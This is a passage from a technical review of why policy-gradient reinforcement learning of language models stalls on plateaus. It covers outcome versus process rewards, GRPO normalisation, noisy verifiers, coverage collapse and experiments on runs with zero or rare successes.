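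These equations have an exact solution. When position i has a logit lead of z, its effective training time (time weighted by the probability of its prefix) is z + sinh z. The next position's effective time is shorter by (z + 1 − e^−z)/2. This lag is about 2 when z is 3 and 2.75 when z is 4.5, so each position trails the one before it by only a few units of effective time.

| Tokens | Initial probability of the response | Time to one half, outcome reward | Time to one half, process reward |
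|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 290 | 22 |
| 20 | 10⁻⁶ | 118,000 | 50 |
| 30 | 10⁻⁹ | 77 million | 81 |

With process rewards, learning time grows only slightly faster than linearly in N. Also crediting each token with later rewards would make learning faster still. One very unlikely token can still cause a long plateau, but the plateau's length depends on that token's probability, not on the product of all the tokens' probabilities.

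### Dividing by the standard deviation

Many developers fine-tune language models with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which subtracts the mean reward of each group of responses and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) solves an idealised version with two outcomes, right and wrong, and a single logit. With a separate logit for each of two responses, the dynamics are twice as fast.

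If a response is right with probability p, the standard deviation of a 0/1 reward is √(p(1 − p)). Dividing the two-action flow by it gives

dp/dt = 2 (p(1 − p))^(3/2),

and the time from p₀ to one half becomes

T = (1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)).

For small p₀ this is about 1/√p₀, whereas the ordinary flow takes about 1/(2p₀). In the final approach, the error also falls like 1/t² instead of 1/t.

For a single prompt, normalisation changes only the speed of training. The policy passes through the same sequence of probabilities, so it still reaches the same plateaus. In the earlier three-action example, with rewards of 1, 0.9 and 0, the near-corner equations give an escape time of about 360 units with normalisation and 46,500 without it. The best action's probability still falls by a factor of ten before the policy escapes. In the 20-token example, normalisation shortens the wait from 118,000 units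 to about 300. The wait still grows exponentially with N, but normalisation halves the exponent.

### Groups without a success

The square-root law assumes an infinitely large group. At p = 0.001, a group of 16 responses contains no success 98.4% of the time, and a group with no success contributes nothing to the update.

In a group of 16 with one success, the normalised advantage of that success is √15, or about 3.9. When p is far below 1/16, normalisation therefore makes the logit difference grow about 3.9 times as fast, averaged over all groups. For a group of size G, the factor is √(G − 1). Because this factor is constant, the time is still proportional to 1/p₀. The next table uses the average update and ignores random variation around it.

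| Initial probability | No normalisation | Normalised, groups of 16 | Normalised, unlimited groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 54 | 17 | 10 |
| 0.001 | 506 | 135 | 32 |
| 0.000001 | 500,000 | 129,000 | 1,000 |

Normalisation makes updates larger when the group contains a success, but it does not make a success more likely to be sampled. On very hard prompts, larger groups help because they are more likely to contain a success and give each success a larger advantage.

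### Verifiers that make mistakes

Rad and colleagues developed their model to study errors by the verifier, the program that marks responses as right or wrong. The verifier accepts a right response with probability TPR and a wrong one with probability FPR. With unlimited groups, the flow depends on the difference J = TPR − FPR. The policy converges to right responses if J is positive and to wrong ones if J is negative. If J is zero, the average update is zero. When Rad and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model on Python tasks with artificial noise, its accuracy rose or fell according to the sign of J.

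They conclude that noise mainly affects the rate of learning and not its final result, provided J is positive. On a plateau, however, noise can affect the rate greatly. Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong responses and rejects 5% of right ones. When the probability p of a right response is small, nearly all accepted responses are false positives. The standard deviation of the reward then stays near 0.22 however small p becomes, so dividing by it no longer compensates for a small p.

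With unlimited groups, a small rate of false positives raises the time to reach one half from 32 units to about 130 when p₀ = 0.001, and from 1,000 to about 121,000 when p₀ is one in a million. The time therefore scales roughly as 1/p₀ again. False negatives similarly slow learning late in training, where they change the 1/t² tail back to 1/t.

### The base-model barrier

The calculations so far give every prefix its own logits, so nothing learned on one prompt carries over to another. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) analyses a model that shares parameters across prefixes. A fixed map turns the prompt, the prefix and a candidate next token into a feature vector with norm at most 1. The token's logit is the inner product of this vector with a weight vector w, and training changes only w. This amounts to training only the last layer of a network.

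Each prompt has exactly one correct response of N tokens, and the vocabulary has k tokens. The margin condition assumes that some weight vector of norm 1 gives the right next token a logit at least γ higher than any other token's, at every position along every correct response. A single set of weights can therefore solve all prompts, and a larger γ makes these weights easier to find.

The learner draws responses from a sampling policy and updates the weights w only after a success, taking a step that raises the log-probability of the successful response. Given the response, this is ordinary supervised learning. The log-probability is concave in w, so the learner avoids the kind of plateaus that softmax policy gradient has, but it still has to wait for a success before each update.

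Let α be a lower bound on the probability with which the sampling policy produces the right response. For prompts that meet this bound, the learner reaches an expected error of ε with about

1/(αγ²ε)

samples, apart from logarithmic factors and the share of such prompts. For γ = 0.1, α = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, this is 200,000. A better scheme first tries the current policy and, if it fails, draws repeatedly on the same prompt from an even mixture of the base model and uniform guessing. It needs about (1/α + 1/ε)/γ² reward queries, or 12,000 in this example.

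These schemes are not quite policy gradient, because they omit the correction for sampling from a different policy. The analysis also lets w start at zero, so the base model helps only by proposing responses. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu report qualitatively similar behaviour for fully on-policy training, but with a slower guaranteed rate.

To bound the average error over all prompts, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu define the likelihood quantile. At level ε, it is the largest p such that the base model gives the right response with probability at least p on all but a share ε of prompts. Suppose a base model gives the right response with probability 0.1 on 90% of prompts and does no better than random guessing, k^−N, on the other 10%. Its likelihood quantile at level 0.2 is 0.1, so reaching an error of 0.2 takes few queries. At level 0.05 the quantile is k^−N, and the bound on the number of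 queries becomes exponential in N.

A matching lower bound shows that this exponential number of queries can be unavoidable. For some base models and feature maps, every algorithm that learns from outcome rewards needs a number of queries at least proportional to the reciprocal of the likelihood quantile, up to logarithmic factors. A better optimiser does not help in these cases, because the learner has to find the right response before it can reinforce it. With exact gradients, by contrast, the natural gradient method can escape a plateau quickly because the gradient already contains information about the best action.

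More efficient pretraining doesn't remove the barrier either. With fewer than about 1/(γ²ε) labelled examples, any pretraining algorithm can end up with a likelihood quantile of at most k^−N at level ε. With many more examples, supervised training alone achieves an error of about ε, which leaves little for reinforcement learning to improve.

These are worst-case results. They require a feature space with at least k/γ² dimensions, which is large enough for prompts to have almost nothing in common. If hard prompts resemble easy ones, training on the easy ones may raise the probability of success on the hard ones. The assumption of a single correct response also makes the problem harder than most real tasks, where many different responses are correct.

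### Searching one token at a time

In the paper's setting, process rewards reduce the worst-case number of verifier queries from exponential to polynomial in the response length N. The learner can check after each token whether the response so far is correct. If the current policy fails on a prompt, the learner builds a response from left to right, drawing each token uniformly at random until the verifier accepts one. Each token takes k attempts on average, so the worst case needs about (Nk + 1/ε)/γ² queries instead of (k^N + 1/ε)/γ². For N = 128 and k = 32, Nk is 4,096 and k^N is about 5 × 10¹⁹².

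For token-by-token search, the relevant property of the base model is the lowest probability it gives to any token of the right response. If each of 128 tokens has probability 0.5, the complete response has probability 3 × 10⁻³⁹, but the search needs only about two attempts per position.

Part of this gain comes from restarting at a correct prefix, which ordinary training on process rewards does not do. The gain also requires a verifier that judges every partial response without error. Such a verifier is hard to build because many prefixes of a real solution are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong.

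Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu tested the prediction with a linear model, responses of 128 tokens and a vocabulary of 32. The prompts were noisy copies of 32 orthogonal vectors, or centres. After 1,000 steps of supervised pretraining, the model gave the right response a probability below 10⁻¹² for four of the centres. They then ran 4,000 steps of on-policy training with 1,024 samples per step. With outcome rewards, the probability for these four centres stayed near zero and the test error levelled off. With process rewards, their average probability rose and the test error continued to fall. Centres with a higher initial probability improved under both kinds of reward.

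The failure with outcome rewards is predictable from the number of samples. Each centre came up about 128,000 times, so if the four probabilities stayed below 10⁻¹², the chance of any success was less than one in a million. Only learning on other centres could have helped. Little of that learning could transfer, because orthogonal prompts share only the weights that link each token to the one before it. The simulation therefore illustrates the barrier but doesn't show how much transfer to expect in a real language model.

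The same paper also compared Qwen3-8B, a language model with further training for reasoning, with its base model on 500 mathematics problems, using 64 attempts to estimate each likelihood. The further-trained model had the higher likelihood quantile at most levels, but on the hardest problems both estimates were zero. With 64 attempts, a true success rate of 1% gives an estimate of zero about half the time, so the comparison can miss improvements from, say, one in a million to one in a thousand.

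### A good start that training spoils

Training can be slow even when the base model often finds the best response. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* for a single prompt, a separate logit for each response and exact gradients. For every ε up to 1/64, they construct a problem in which the best response starts with a probability of at least 1/6. During training, this probability falls to about exp(−C/√ε) for some constant C, even as the expected reward keeps rising, a decline they call coverage collapse. Getting within ε of the best reward then takes a number of steps at least proportional to the reciprocal of that reduced probability.

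A small example shows how the collapse can happen. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 0.2, the second-best has a reward of 0.99 and a probability of 0.4, and ten bad ones each have a reward of 0 and a probability of 0.04. As the policy learns to avoid the bad responses, each of their logits falls by about 2.2. The sum of all the logits is fixed, so the other two must rise by a total of about 22. Most of that increase goes to the second-best response because it is more likely than the best one and has almost the same reward. In the exact solution of the gradient flow, the best response's probability falls from 0.2 to about 2 × 10⁻⁸, and the two good responses become equally likely only after about ten billion units of time. Without the bad responses, and starting from the same two-to-one odds, this would take about 144 units.

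This is the trap from the three-action bandit, but the many bad actions make it much deeper. The plateau lowers the reward by only 0.01 here, so it matters only to someone who needs the last percentage point. If the gap between the two good responses were 0.1, the best response's probability would barely fall.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* that with K actions, on-policy training needs at least on the order of x^−(K−1) steps if the best action starts with a small probability x and the relative probabilities of the others are fixed. For three actions, this agrees with the inverse-square law from the near-corner equations. The result concerns the limit in which x is far smaller than every other probability, so K should not simply be set to the number of possible responses in a language model. Bad responses that start out rarer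 than the best one add little to the delay.

Huang and colleagues show that a KL penalty towards the base model does not prevent the collapse. The policy can get within ε of the best reward only if the penalty's weight is at most of order ε. At that weight, the penalty noticeably counteracts the collapse only after the best response has become extremely rare.

### Moving the reference and reusing old samples

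Huang and colleagues propose resetting the reference policy periodically. In each round, the learner maximises reward minus a strong KL penalty for moving away from its current policy, then uses the resulting policy as the new reference. With a penalty weight of 1/η, the exact solution of each round is the natural policy gradient update with step size η. Under this update, the best response's probability cannot collapse. In the example with ten bad responses, 69 exact rounds with η = 1 would make the best response as likely as the mediocre one.

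In practice, each round consists of ordinary gradient steps, which only approximate this solution. The theorem still holds if the errors are very small. For example, if the best response starts with probability 1/6 and training has 100 rounds, each round must end within a KL divergence of about 5 × 10⁻⁸ of its target. Strong penalties make this feasible by keeping the policy from moving far within a round, so the gradient does not vanish.

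A simplified version of PPO with resets and without clipping needs a number of gradient steps at most proportional to 1/ε³, ignoring logarithmic and problem-dependent factors. This bound also covers sampled gradients if the batches are large enough to control their errors. The method therefore avoids the failure of the natural gradient with one sample per step by using more samples. On the hard problems that Huang and colleagues constructed, ordinary policy gradient needs exponentially many steps in 1/√ε, even with exact gradients.

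Wang and colleagues reach a similar result with outdated samples. Their method draws responses from a frozen copy of the policy for S gradient steps, trains on them in proportion to their rewards, and then updates the copy. If S is large, each stage approaches a policy proportional to π(a)r(a). When the rewards of the best and second-best actions are 1 and 0.9, a complete stage multiplies the odds of the best action by 1.11. Closing a deficit of six logits, as in the three-action trap, therefore takes 57 complete stages.

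When S is proportional to 1/x, training takes at most on the order of (1/x) log(1/x) gradient steps in total, whereas on-policy training takes at least x^−(K−1). Wang and colleagues simulated bandits with 10 and 100 arms, in which the best arm had a reward of 1, the second-best had 0.7 and the others had 0.3. On-policy training soon stalled near the second-best arm. Training with S = 512 was slower at first but approached the best arm steadily. The error eventually falls at order 1/t in both cases, so stale samples shorten the plateau without changing the eventual convergence rate.

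This advantage depends on the trap. With only two actions and rewards of 1 and 0, training on samples from a policy frozen at x = 0.001 would take about 4,000 units of flow time to make the actions equally likely, compared with 506 for the on-policy flow. The method also depends on the zero point of the rewards, since adding 1 to every reward would change the ratio from 1/0.9 to 2/1.9 and double the number of complete stages needed. The theory assumes unlimited samples, but a finite batch of frozen samples cannot raise the odds of the best response if it contains no example of it.

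### Convergence with shared parameters

In a tabular bandit, policy gradient with exact gradients always converges to the best policy. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Mei et al., 2025) shows that this can fail when actions share parameters, again in a setting where the logits are linear in fixed features.

One example has four actions with rewards of 9, 8, 7 and 6 and feature vectors (0, −2), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (2, 0). Raising the second weight by 1 raises the second action's logit by 1 but lowers the best action's by 2. When the policy almost always picks the second action, the two worse actions are far more common than the best one. They pull the mean reward below 8, so the gradient reinforces the second action and makes the best one even rarer. In a tabular policy, where each action has its own logit, the worse actions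 would eventually become rare enough for the best one to recover. Here the best action's probability falls faster than theirs, so the policy never moves away from the second action.

Swapping the feature vectors of the second and third actions makes training converge from every starting point. The features fit the rewards almost equally badly in both cases, with errors of 14.2 and 14.3, so the quality of the fit cannot explain the difference.

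A perfect fit does not guarantee convergence either. In another example, three actions have rewards of 12, 8 and 4 and features (8, 0), (2, 5) and (2, 1). Weights of 1.5 and 1 reproduce the rewards exactly. But near the second action's corner, when the third action is the main alternative, the gradient moves the weights in the direction (0, 4), which is the second action's feature vector minus the third's. This raises the worst action's logit and leaves the best action's unchanged, so the ratio of the best action's probability to the worst action's falls. With a tabular policy, that ratio always rises near such a corner, and its rise eventually ends the plateau.

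An earlier paper, *Ordering-based Conditions for Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods*, claimed that softmax policy gradient converges whenever some linear function of the features ranks the actions in the same order as their rewards. Lin and colleagues report a counterexample to that claim and add a second condition. For three actions with features φ₁, φ₂ and φ₃, in order of decreasing reward, it is

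(φ₂ − φ₃) · (φ₁ − φ₃) > 0.

Near the second action's corner, this means the push from the third action towards the second also favours the best action over the third. In the failing example with a perfect fit, the product is −4. With more actions, the paper requires similar inequalities for many triples. Under these conditions, training with exact gradients converges to the best action. With sampled gradients and a suitably small learning rate, the error falls like 1/t. Giving each action its own table entry satisfies all the inequalities, so the theorem covers the tabular bandit.

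For the natural gradient with linear features, the earlier paper gives a simpler condition, which is that the best linear fit to the rewards ranks the best action first. The natural gradient therefore converges in the example with a perfect fit, where the ordinary gradient can fail forever. The guarantee for reference resets also covers that example, because it assumes that rewards are linear in the features, and there they are.

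A language model has far more responses than features, so no one could check the inequalities for every response. The inequalities are sufficient conditions, so violating some of them doesn't prove that training gets stuck. But they show that the guarantee of eventual convergence, which held for every bandit with a table of logits, doesn't automatically extend to networks.

*Off-Policy Learning in Large Action Spaces* (Aouali and Sakhi, 2025) states an even more pessimistic result for policies trained on logged data, such as past recommendations and users' responses. For some problems with shared linear features, the number of local maxima grows exponentially with the number of actions. For some, gradient ascent also stays on a plateau for a time proportional to the number of actions. The objectives studied are linear in the action probabilities, as expected reward is, so similar landscapes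 are plausible in on-policy training. How often training ends in a bad local maximum depends not only on the number of maxima but also on the starting point and the size of the region that leads to each maximum.

Aouali and Sakhi recommend maximising a reward-weighted log-likelihood, which is concave for these policies and therefore has no bad local maxima. In experiments with 60,000 to one million actions, this often gave better policies than maximising more accurate estimates of expected reward. However, with a separate logit for each action and weights equal to the rewards, one round of training ends at a policy proportional to π₀(a)r(a), where π₀ is the policy that generated the data. This policy does not put all its probability on the best action. Aouali and Sakhi accept this bias because gradient ascent can reliably maximise the objective.

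## Experiments on neural networks and language models

When a policy has a separate logit for every action, researchers can calculate the cause of a long plateau, but in a neural network a flat reward curve can have several causes, and few experiments separate them. The strongest evidence for softmax plateaus comes from small classifiers, where researchers can choose the starting policy and compute exact gradients. In language models, most flat curves come from runs where the model almost never produced a correct response.

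### A classifier trained towards the wrong digit

Mei and Osband tested whether a network that gives a wrong answer higher probability takes longer to recover. They turned MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, into a bandit problem. The network was given an image, picked one of ten digits, and received a reward of 1 for a correct choice and 0 otherwise. It had two hidden layers of 100 units and used the same parameters for every image.

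They first trained the network to give every image the same label, for 1, 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps. Then they ran 10,000 steps of ordinary policy gradient or of their gated version, in batches of 100 images. They ran each setting 100 times, ten for each label. The final test error rose steadily with the number of initial same-label steps under ordinary policy gradient, but stayed about the same with gating.

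Only the length of the wrong training varied, so that training must have caused the slower recovery. But this doesn't show that the softmax was the reason, because long training towards one label also changes the hidden layers. Sampling could also matter. If the learner draws one digit per image, a run has a million draws, and a digit with probability one in a million would come up about once. But a lack of successes at the start can't fully explain the slower recovery, because the gated runs began from the same policies and recovered.

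The trap that gating provably removes can't explain the result either. Suppose the network answers 3 to an image of a 7. All nine wrong digits earn 0, so no digit is worse than 3, and with a tabular policy nothing would reinforce 3 at the expense of 7. Gating would make the escape slightly slower, as in the two-action calculation. Its advantage here must come from something the bandit theorem leaves out, such as sampling noise or shared parameters. For example, about one image in ten shows a 3, and the rewards for those images may also raise the probability of answering 3 to all the others.

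### Five explanations for a flat curve

The same ambiguity affects every experiment on language models. The table lists the main explanations and a way to check each of them.

| Explanation | Sign during the flat stretch | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax saturation | Successes occur, but the correct response gains probability very slowly | Use exact gradients and see whether training is still slow |
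| No sampled successes | Every attempt in every group fails | Draw more attempts per step |
| Shared parameters | Probabilities on a prompt change although the model never succeeds on it | Train on that prompt alone |
| Clipping | Many tokens reach the limit on probability changes | Remove the limit |
| Optimiser effects | The size of the steps does not follow the size of the gradient | Compare optimisers and learning rates |

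Saturation and missing successes are hard to separate because both arise when the model rarely samples a correct response. When it does sample one, the update pushes towards that response as strongly as a supervised example would, except that it is multiplied by the advantage. The factor π(a) in the exact gradient is the probability of sampling that response. With enough samples, training follows the exact gradient and is slow, but with too few it makes no progress until the first success.

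### Vanishing gradients in language models

The general result for language models comes from Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*. For a given prompt, let σ be the standard deviation of the reward over the model's responses. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the length of the gradient of expected reward for this prompt is at most

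6 L γ σ^(2/3),

where L is the length of the response in tokens and γ measures how strongly the parameters can affect the logits. The bound holds for any network with a softmax output. It is loose, however. For a table with two single-token responses, rewards of 0 and 1 and a success probability of one in a million, σ is 0.001 and the bound is 0.06, but the actual gradient has length 0.0000014.

A near-deterministic policy has a small σ, but so does a policy that spreads its probability over many responses with the same reward. Razin and colleagues consider the second case more relevant because language models rarely put almost all their probability on one response. Most plateaus in fine-tuning therefore probably don't occur near policies that are deterministic over complete responses, although the model may still be nearly certain of individual tokens.

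They looked for such prompts in GRUE, a benchmark of seven text-generation datasets, using the small pretrained models GPT-2 and T5-base. In three datasets, a substantial number of prompts had a σ near zero and a low average reward. Two of those datasets were NarrativeQA, which asks questions about a text, and ToTTo, which asks for a sentence describing a table. The pretrained model often continued the input instead of doing the task, so nearly all its responses earned the same low reward.

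PPO fine-tuning changed rewards less on low-σ prompts than on others. On NarrativeQA, the correlation between a prompt's initial σ and the change in its average reward was 0.48 for PPO and 0.05 for supervised training on reference answers. PPO also did worse relative to supervised training on datasets with more low-σ prompts. These are correlations, and the estimates of σ used only ten responses per prompt. A response with probability 0.01 has a 90% chance of not appearing in ten samples, so some prompts with a measured σ of zero may have had rare good responses.

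### The same question with exact gradients

To rule out poor sampling, Razin and colleagues turned to classification, where the exact gradient is easy to compute because a network has few possible outputs. They used a small network on MNIST, a larger one on CIFAR10 (photographs of objects) and a small language model, BERT-mini, on STS-B (pairs of sentences rated for similarity).

During pretraining, each example had several randomly chosen labels in addition to its own, and the model learned to spread its probability evenly over them. Fine-tuning then gave a reward of 1 for a single label and −1 for every other label. For some examples, the rewarded label was not among the pretraining labels, so the model gave it very little probability. Policy gradient failed to reach a high reward on these examples in a reasonable time, even with exact gradients. It worked well on the other examples, and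 with supervised training the model quickly learned both kinds.

The comparison with supervised training is informative because, for the same network and a single example, the two gradients point in the same direction and differ only in size. If the correct label has probability p, the expected reward is 2p − 1, and its gradient is 2p times the gradient of log p, which supervised training follows. The policy gradient is therefore weaker when p is small. The experiment used no sampling or clipping, and both methods used the same optimiser, Adam, which rescales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradient.

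Of these experiments, this one comes closest to isolating the softmax effect. Shared parameters could still contribute, because easy examples produce larger gradients and may dominate each update. Adam doesn't correct this imbalance, because it rescales the gradient of the whole batch. Training on the hard examples alone would show how much the easy ones matter.

For linear models with unrelated inputs, the paper proves that policy gradient needs time at least proportional to 1/σ², while supervised training needs time proportional to log(1/σ). With right-or-wrong rewards and a small success probability p, σ² is proportional to p, so the lower bound for policy gradient has the same 1/p scaling as in the bandit.

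### Entropy bonuses, larger steps and a supervised start

The same study tried several common remedies on NarrativeQA. The table shows the average training reward after PPO, over three runs per setting.

| Setting | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Default | 0.101 |
| Learning rate 10, 100 or 1,000 times higher | 0.012, 0.053, 0.039 |
| Sampling temperature of 1.5, 2 or 2.5 instead of 1 | 0.077, 0.060, 0.044 |
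| Entropy bonus with weight 0.01, 0.1 or 1 | 0.080, 0.024, 0.011 |
| Supervised phase before PPO | 0.537 |

None of the first three remedies beat the default, and larger entropy bonuses did more harm. The remedies also failed to raise the training reward above the default on ToTTo and CommonGen, a dataset in which the model writes a sentence from given words. Razin and colleagues attribute this to the enormous number of possible responses. The result therefore doesn't contradict the bandit theory, in which a bonus shortens a plateau when there are only a few actions. The experiments used small models and bonuses of fixed weight, so other schedules might still help.

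With 40% of the usual supervised steps and labels for only 1% of the prompts, PPO reached 96% of the reward it achieved after the full supervised phase. The shorter phase also greatly reduced the number of prompts with a small σ. This agrees with the vanishing-gradient explanation, but a few hundred examples also teach the model what the task is. The model then produces good responses more often, which would help under almost any explanation for the initial plateau.

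### Reward models that differ too little

Razin and colleagues later extended the analysis to reward models, networks trained to predict human preferences. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the time needed to raise expected reward by a fixed amount grows at least in proportion to v^(−1/3), where v is the average variance of the reward under the starting policy. If the variance is a thousand times smaller, this lower bound is ten times larger. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the gradient starts small and can't grow quickly.

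In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, against six reward models. A separate, high-quality reward model stood in for human preferences, and its scores served as the true reward. One of the six ranked responses exactly as this standard did but gave them more similar scores. Training against this perfectly accurate model raised the true reward much more slowly than training against less accurate ones. After one pass through the data, initial reward variance had a correlation of 0.98 with the gain in training reward and 0.83 with the gain in true reward.

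The compressed reward model keeps the ranking and changes only the differences between scores, so the experiment directly tests the effect of those differences. The result supports the prediction that smaller reward gaps slow training, but any gradient method climbs more slowly when rewards differ less, with or without a softmax. The experiment doesn't test escape from a plateau, because the starting model produced responses of varying quality and its reward rose from the first pass onwards.

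High variance isn't enough either. In a second set of experiments with several language models, the reward model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in the training reward but not the largest gain in the true reward, because it was inaccurate.

### Runs that never earn a reward

Some flat reward curves have a simpler cause than a softmax plateau. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, describes a run whose reward stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps. Every attempt in every group failed, so there was no gradient for the softmax, clipping or the optimiser to shrink or distort.

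Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested ways out of this situation. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct had to find a path from the centre of a star-shaped graph to the end of one of its branches. At the start of training, it never succeeded on graphs with ten branches of ten nodes each. Choosing a branch at random and following it correctly would succeed one time in ten, so the model was failing at more than choosing the right branch.

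The success rate stayed at zero with four methods. One was a variant of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation, and another rewarded the model for producing at least one correct response among several. The other two estimated the value of each reasoning step by completing the response many times from that point. But all four methods solved the task on a graph with three branches of three nodes, where the model started with about 20% success.

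The step-by-step methods failed on the hard graph because their rewards weren't dense. A step gets no credit if every completion fails both with and without it. Prakash and Buvanesh then used stronger models to complete the responses, which gave about half of the steps a nonzero advantage. The trained model still failed, often repeating characters or words until it ran out of space, so a nonzero gradient is evidently not enough if it points in an unhelpful direction. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the stronger models were too different from the one in training.

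Mixing in an equal number of easier graphs, with no change to the algorithm, enabled the model to learn the hard task, but only for some types of easier graph. When the easier graphs had five branches of five nodes, the model eventually solved the hard task as well. When they had two branches of five nodes, it learned to check only two branches. When they had five branches of two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly and never learned to backtrack. In both failed cases, the average reward levelled off near 0.5, the average for solving all the easy graphs and none of the hard ones.

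A model trained only on graphs with five branches of five nodes solved about 65% of the hard graphs. This is direct evidence for the role of shared parameters, because training on easy graphs could not have changed the model's success on hard ones if each prompt had its own table of logits.

### Runs that stay flat and then jump

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced a curve that looks much like those from the bandit calculations. They asked Qwen3-4B-Instruct to write programs that sort strings of coloured symbols, using an invented language. The model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each. Training with GRPO made no progress when only fully correct programs were rewarded.

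They then rewarded the model for the share of test cases that each program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of programs fully correct. After this warm-up, they switched back to the strict reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 more steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

The learning curve's long flat stretch and sudden rise agree with softmax theory, since the two-action bandit's curve has the same shape. But rare successes would also produce this shape. Each step used 48 prompts with 16 attempts each, so a success rate of 0.01% gives one success every 13 steps on average. Shared parameters probably made the jump sharper, because one strategy solves the whole family of problems. Clipping could also have slowed the increase in rare tokens' probabilities if training took several gradient steps per batch.

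Measuring the success rate during the plateau would help distinguish these explanations. In a bandit with exact gradients, while the probability of success p is small, 1/p falls by a roughly constant amount per step. A run that has not yet had a success shows no such trend. The difference is hard to see in a reward curve on a linear scale, because success rates of 0.01% and 0.5% both look like zero.

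In *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026) looked for early signs of such jumps on individual mathematics problems. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 1,024 problems for ten steps, with eight attempts per problem at each step. Then they replayed part of the training twice from the same checkpoint, changing only the random sampling. Failed attempts had higher entropy in their opening tokens on problems the model later solved than on problems it didn't solve.

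That would make sense if near-certainty about the first few tokens kept the model from finding a solution. But the problems with higher entropy may simply be ones that the model already had some chance of solving. Chance also accounts for many of the jumps. A problem counted as solved if any of 64 attempts was correct, and a model with a true success rate of 1% on a problem fails all 64 attempts 53% of the time. In one of the replays, an average of 120 training problems went from unsolved to solved, and 116 went from solved to unsolved.

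Zhu and colleagues also used their finding to change the training. When every attempt at a problem fails, their method puts heavier penalties on the failures with the most uncertainty near the start, so the attempts still produce a gradient. This raised the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts by 10.0 percentage points on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and by 6.6 points on AIME 2025. Penalising failures spreads probability over other responses, so it could help with saturation as well as when no attempt succeeds.

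### Counting successful groups

The best evidence on what happens when a model's samples lack successes comes from Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*. They trained small language models from scratch on nine million simple puzzle games, which let them control how often the models tried the right action before reinforcement learning began.

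In a typical game, a key opens a chest four times out of five. In 5% of games the lock has changed, and only another tool, such as a hammer, works. After two failures with the key, the chance that the lock has changed is 57%. On the last move, the hammer wins 57% of the time and the key 35%. The frequency of the switch from key to hammer in the training games ranged from one in 23 such decisions to one in 23,000.

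Each standard run of GRPO used 102,400 attempts. When the switch appeared in the games once in 23 decisions, 21 of 30 runs learned it. When it appeared once in 232 decisions or less often, none of 90 runs learned it. Of 210 runs, 53 learned to switch on all nine test rules, 138 on none, and only 19 on some but not all.

The expected number of groups in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated from the base model before training, predicted which runs would succeed. Half the runs succeeded when this number was about 35, and nine in ten when it was about 80. With four to eight times the usual number of attempts, 15 of 20 runs learned a switch that no run had learned before, almost exactly as predicted.

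Softmax saturation would lead to a similar result, because the escape time in a bandit is proportional to 1/p, so the expected number of successes over that time is roughly constant. The experiments with group size distinguish the two explanations. With the total number of attempts fixed, nine of ten runs succeeded with groups of 4, compared with one of ten with groups of 256. Subtracting the group's average reward multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G for groups of size G, which is 0.75 for groups of 4 and 0.996 for groups of 256. Larger groups would therefore have done slightly better if training had followed the expected gradient.

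The average gradient therefore can't explain why large groups failed, so saturation can't either. Random variation can explain the failure, because a run with groups of 256 includes only 400 problems, and the lock has changed in about 20 of them.

The size of the update after each success evidently matters too, as well as finding successes. In tests of twelve changes to the training method, runs with plain stochastic gradient descent or a lower learning rate needed two to three times as many successful groups. The experiments don't show how much of the threshold of 35 comes from the softmax. Limiting the length of the gradient made no detectable difference, nor did varying the model size between 1.3 and 85 million parameters. PPO-style clipping had no effect because each batch had only one gradient step.

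Adding a KL penalty or dividing by the group's standard deviation raised the threshold by about half. The result for division is surprising because, in the bandit model, division speeds up learning from rare successes. One possible reason is that division also magnifies rare failures in groups that mostly succeed, as most groups in this game do. The optimiser, a variant of Adam, may also have cancelled some of the expected gain by rescaling the gradients.

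In runs where the model very rarely switched to the hammer, training made the switch even rarer, by between a quarter and a half. With only two actions and exact gradients, the better action never loses probability. Here, though, the key is the better choice after a single failure, and shared parameters may have carried that preference over to the decision after two failures. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found strong sharing between rules. In one run, the model never tried the alternative tool on one of the rules, yet its probability of switching on that rule rose by 93 percentage points. Moves that earn nothing could also have reinforced the key, as the worst action does in the three-action trap.

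### Mid-training on self-generated solutions

Mid-training is an extra phase of training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. In *Mid-Training with Self-Generated Data Improves Reinforcement Learning in Language Models*, RRV, Dineen and colleagues (2026) used it to teach a model several ways of solving each problem. They prompted Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to solve about 7,100 school mathematics problems with up to 64 strategies, such as working backwards. They kept the correct solutions, fine-tuned the same model on them and then applied GRPO.

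The theoretical argument concerns a single token. If the model gives a token probability 1 − ε, sampling and rewarding that token changes its probability by about ηAε², where η is the learning rate and A the advantage. If N tokens are equally likely, the change is ηA(1/N)(1 − 1/N). Leaving out ηA, this is 0.19 for four tokens, compared with 0.0001 for a token with probability 0.99. A model that spreads probability over several continuations should therefore change more with each update. But the ε² formula applies when the model samples the token it already favors. If it instead samples a rare alternative of probability ε and is rewarded, that alternative gains about 2ηAε.

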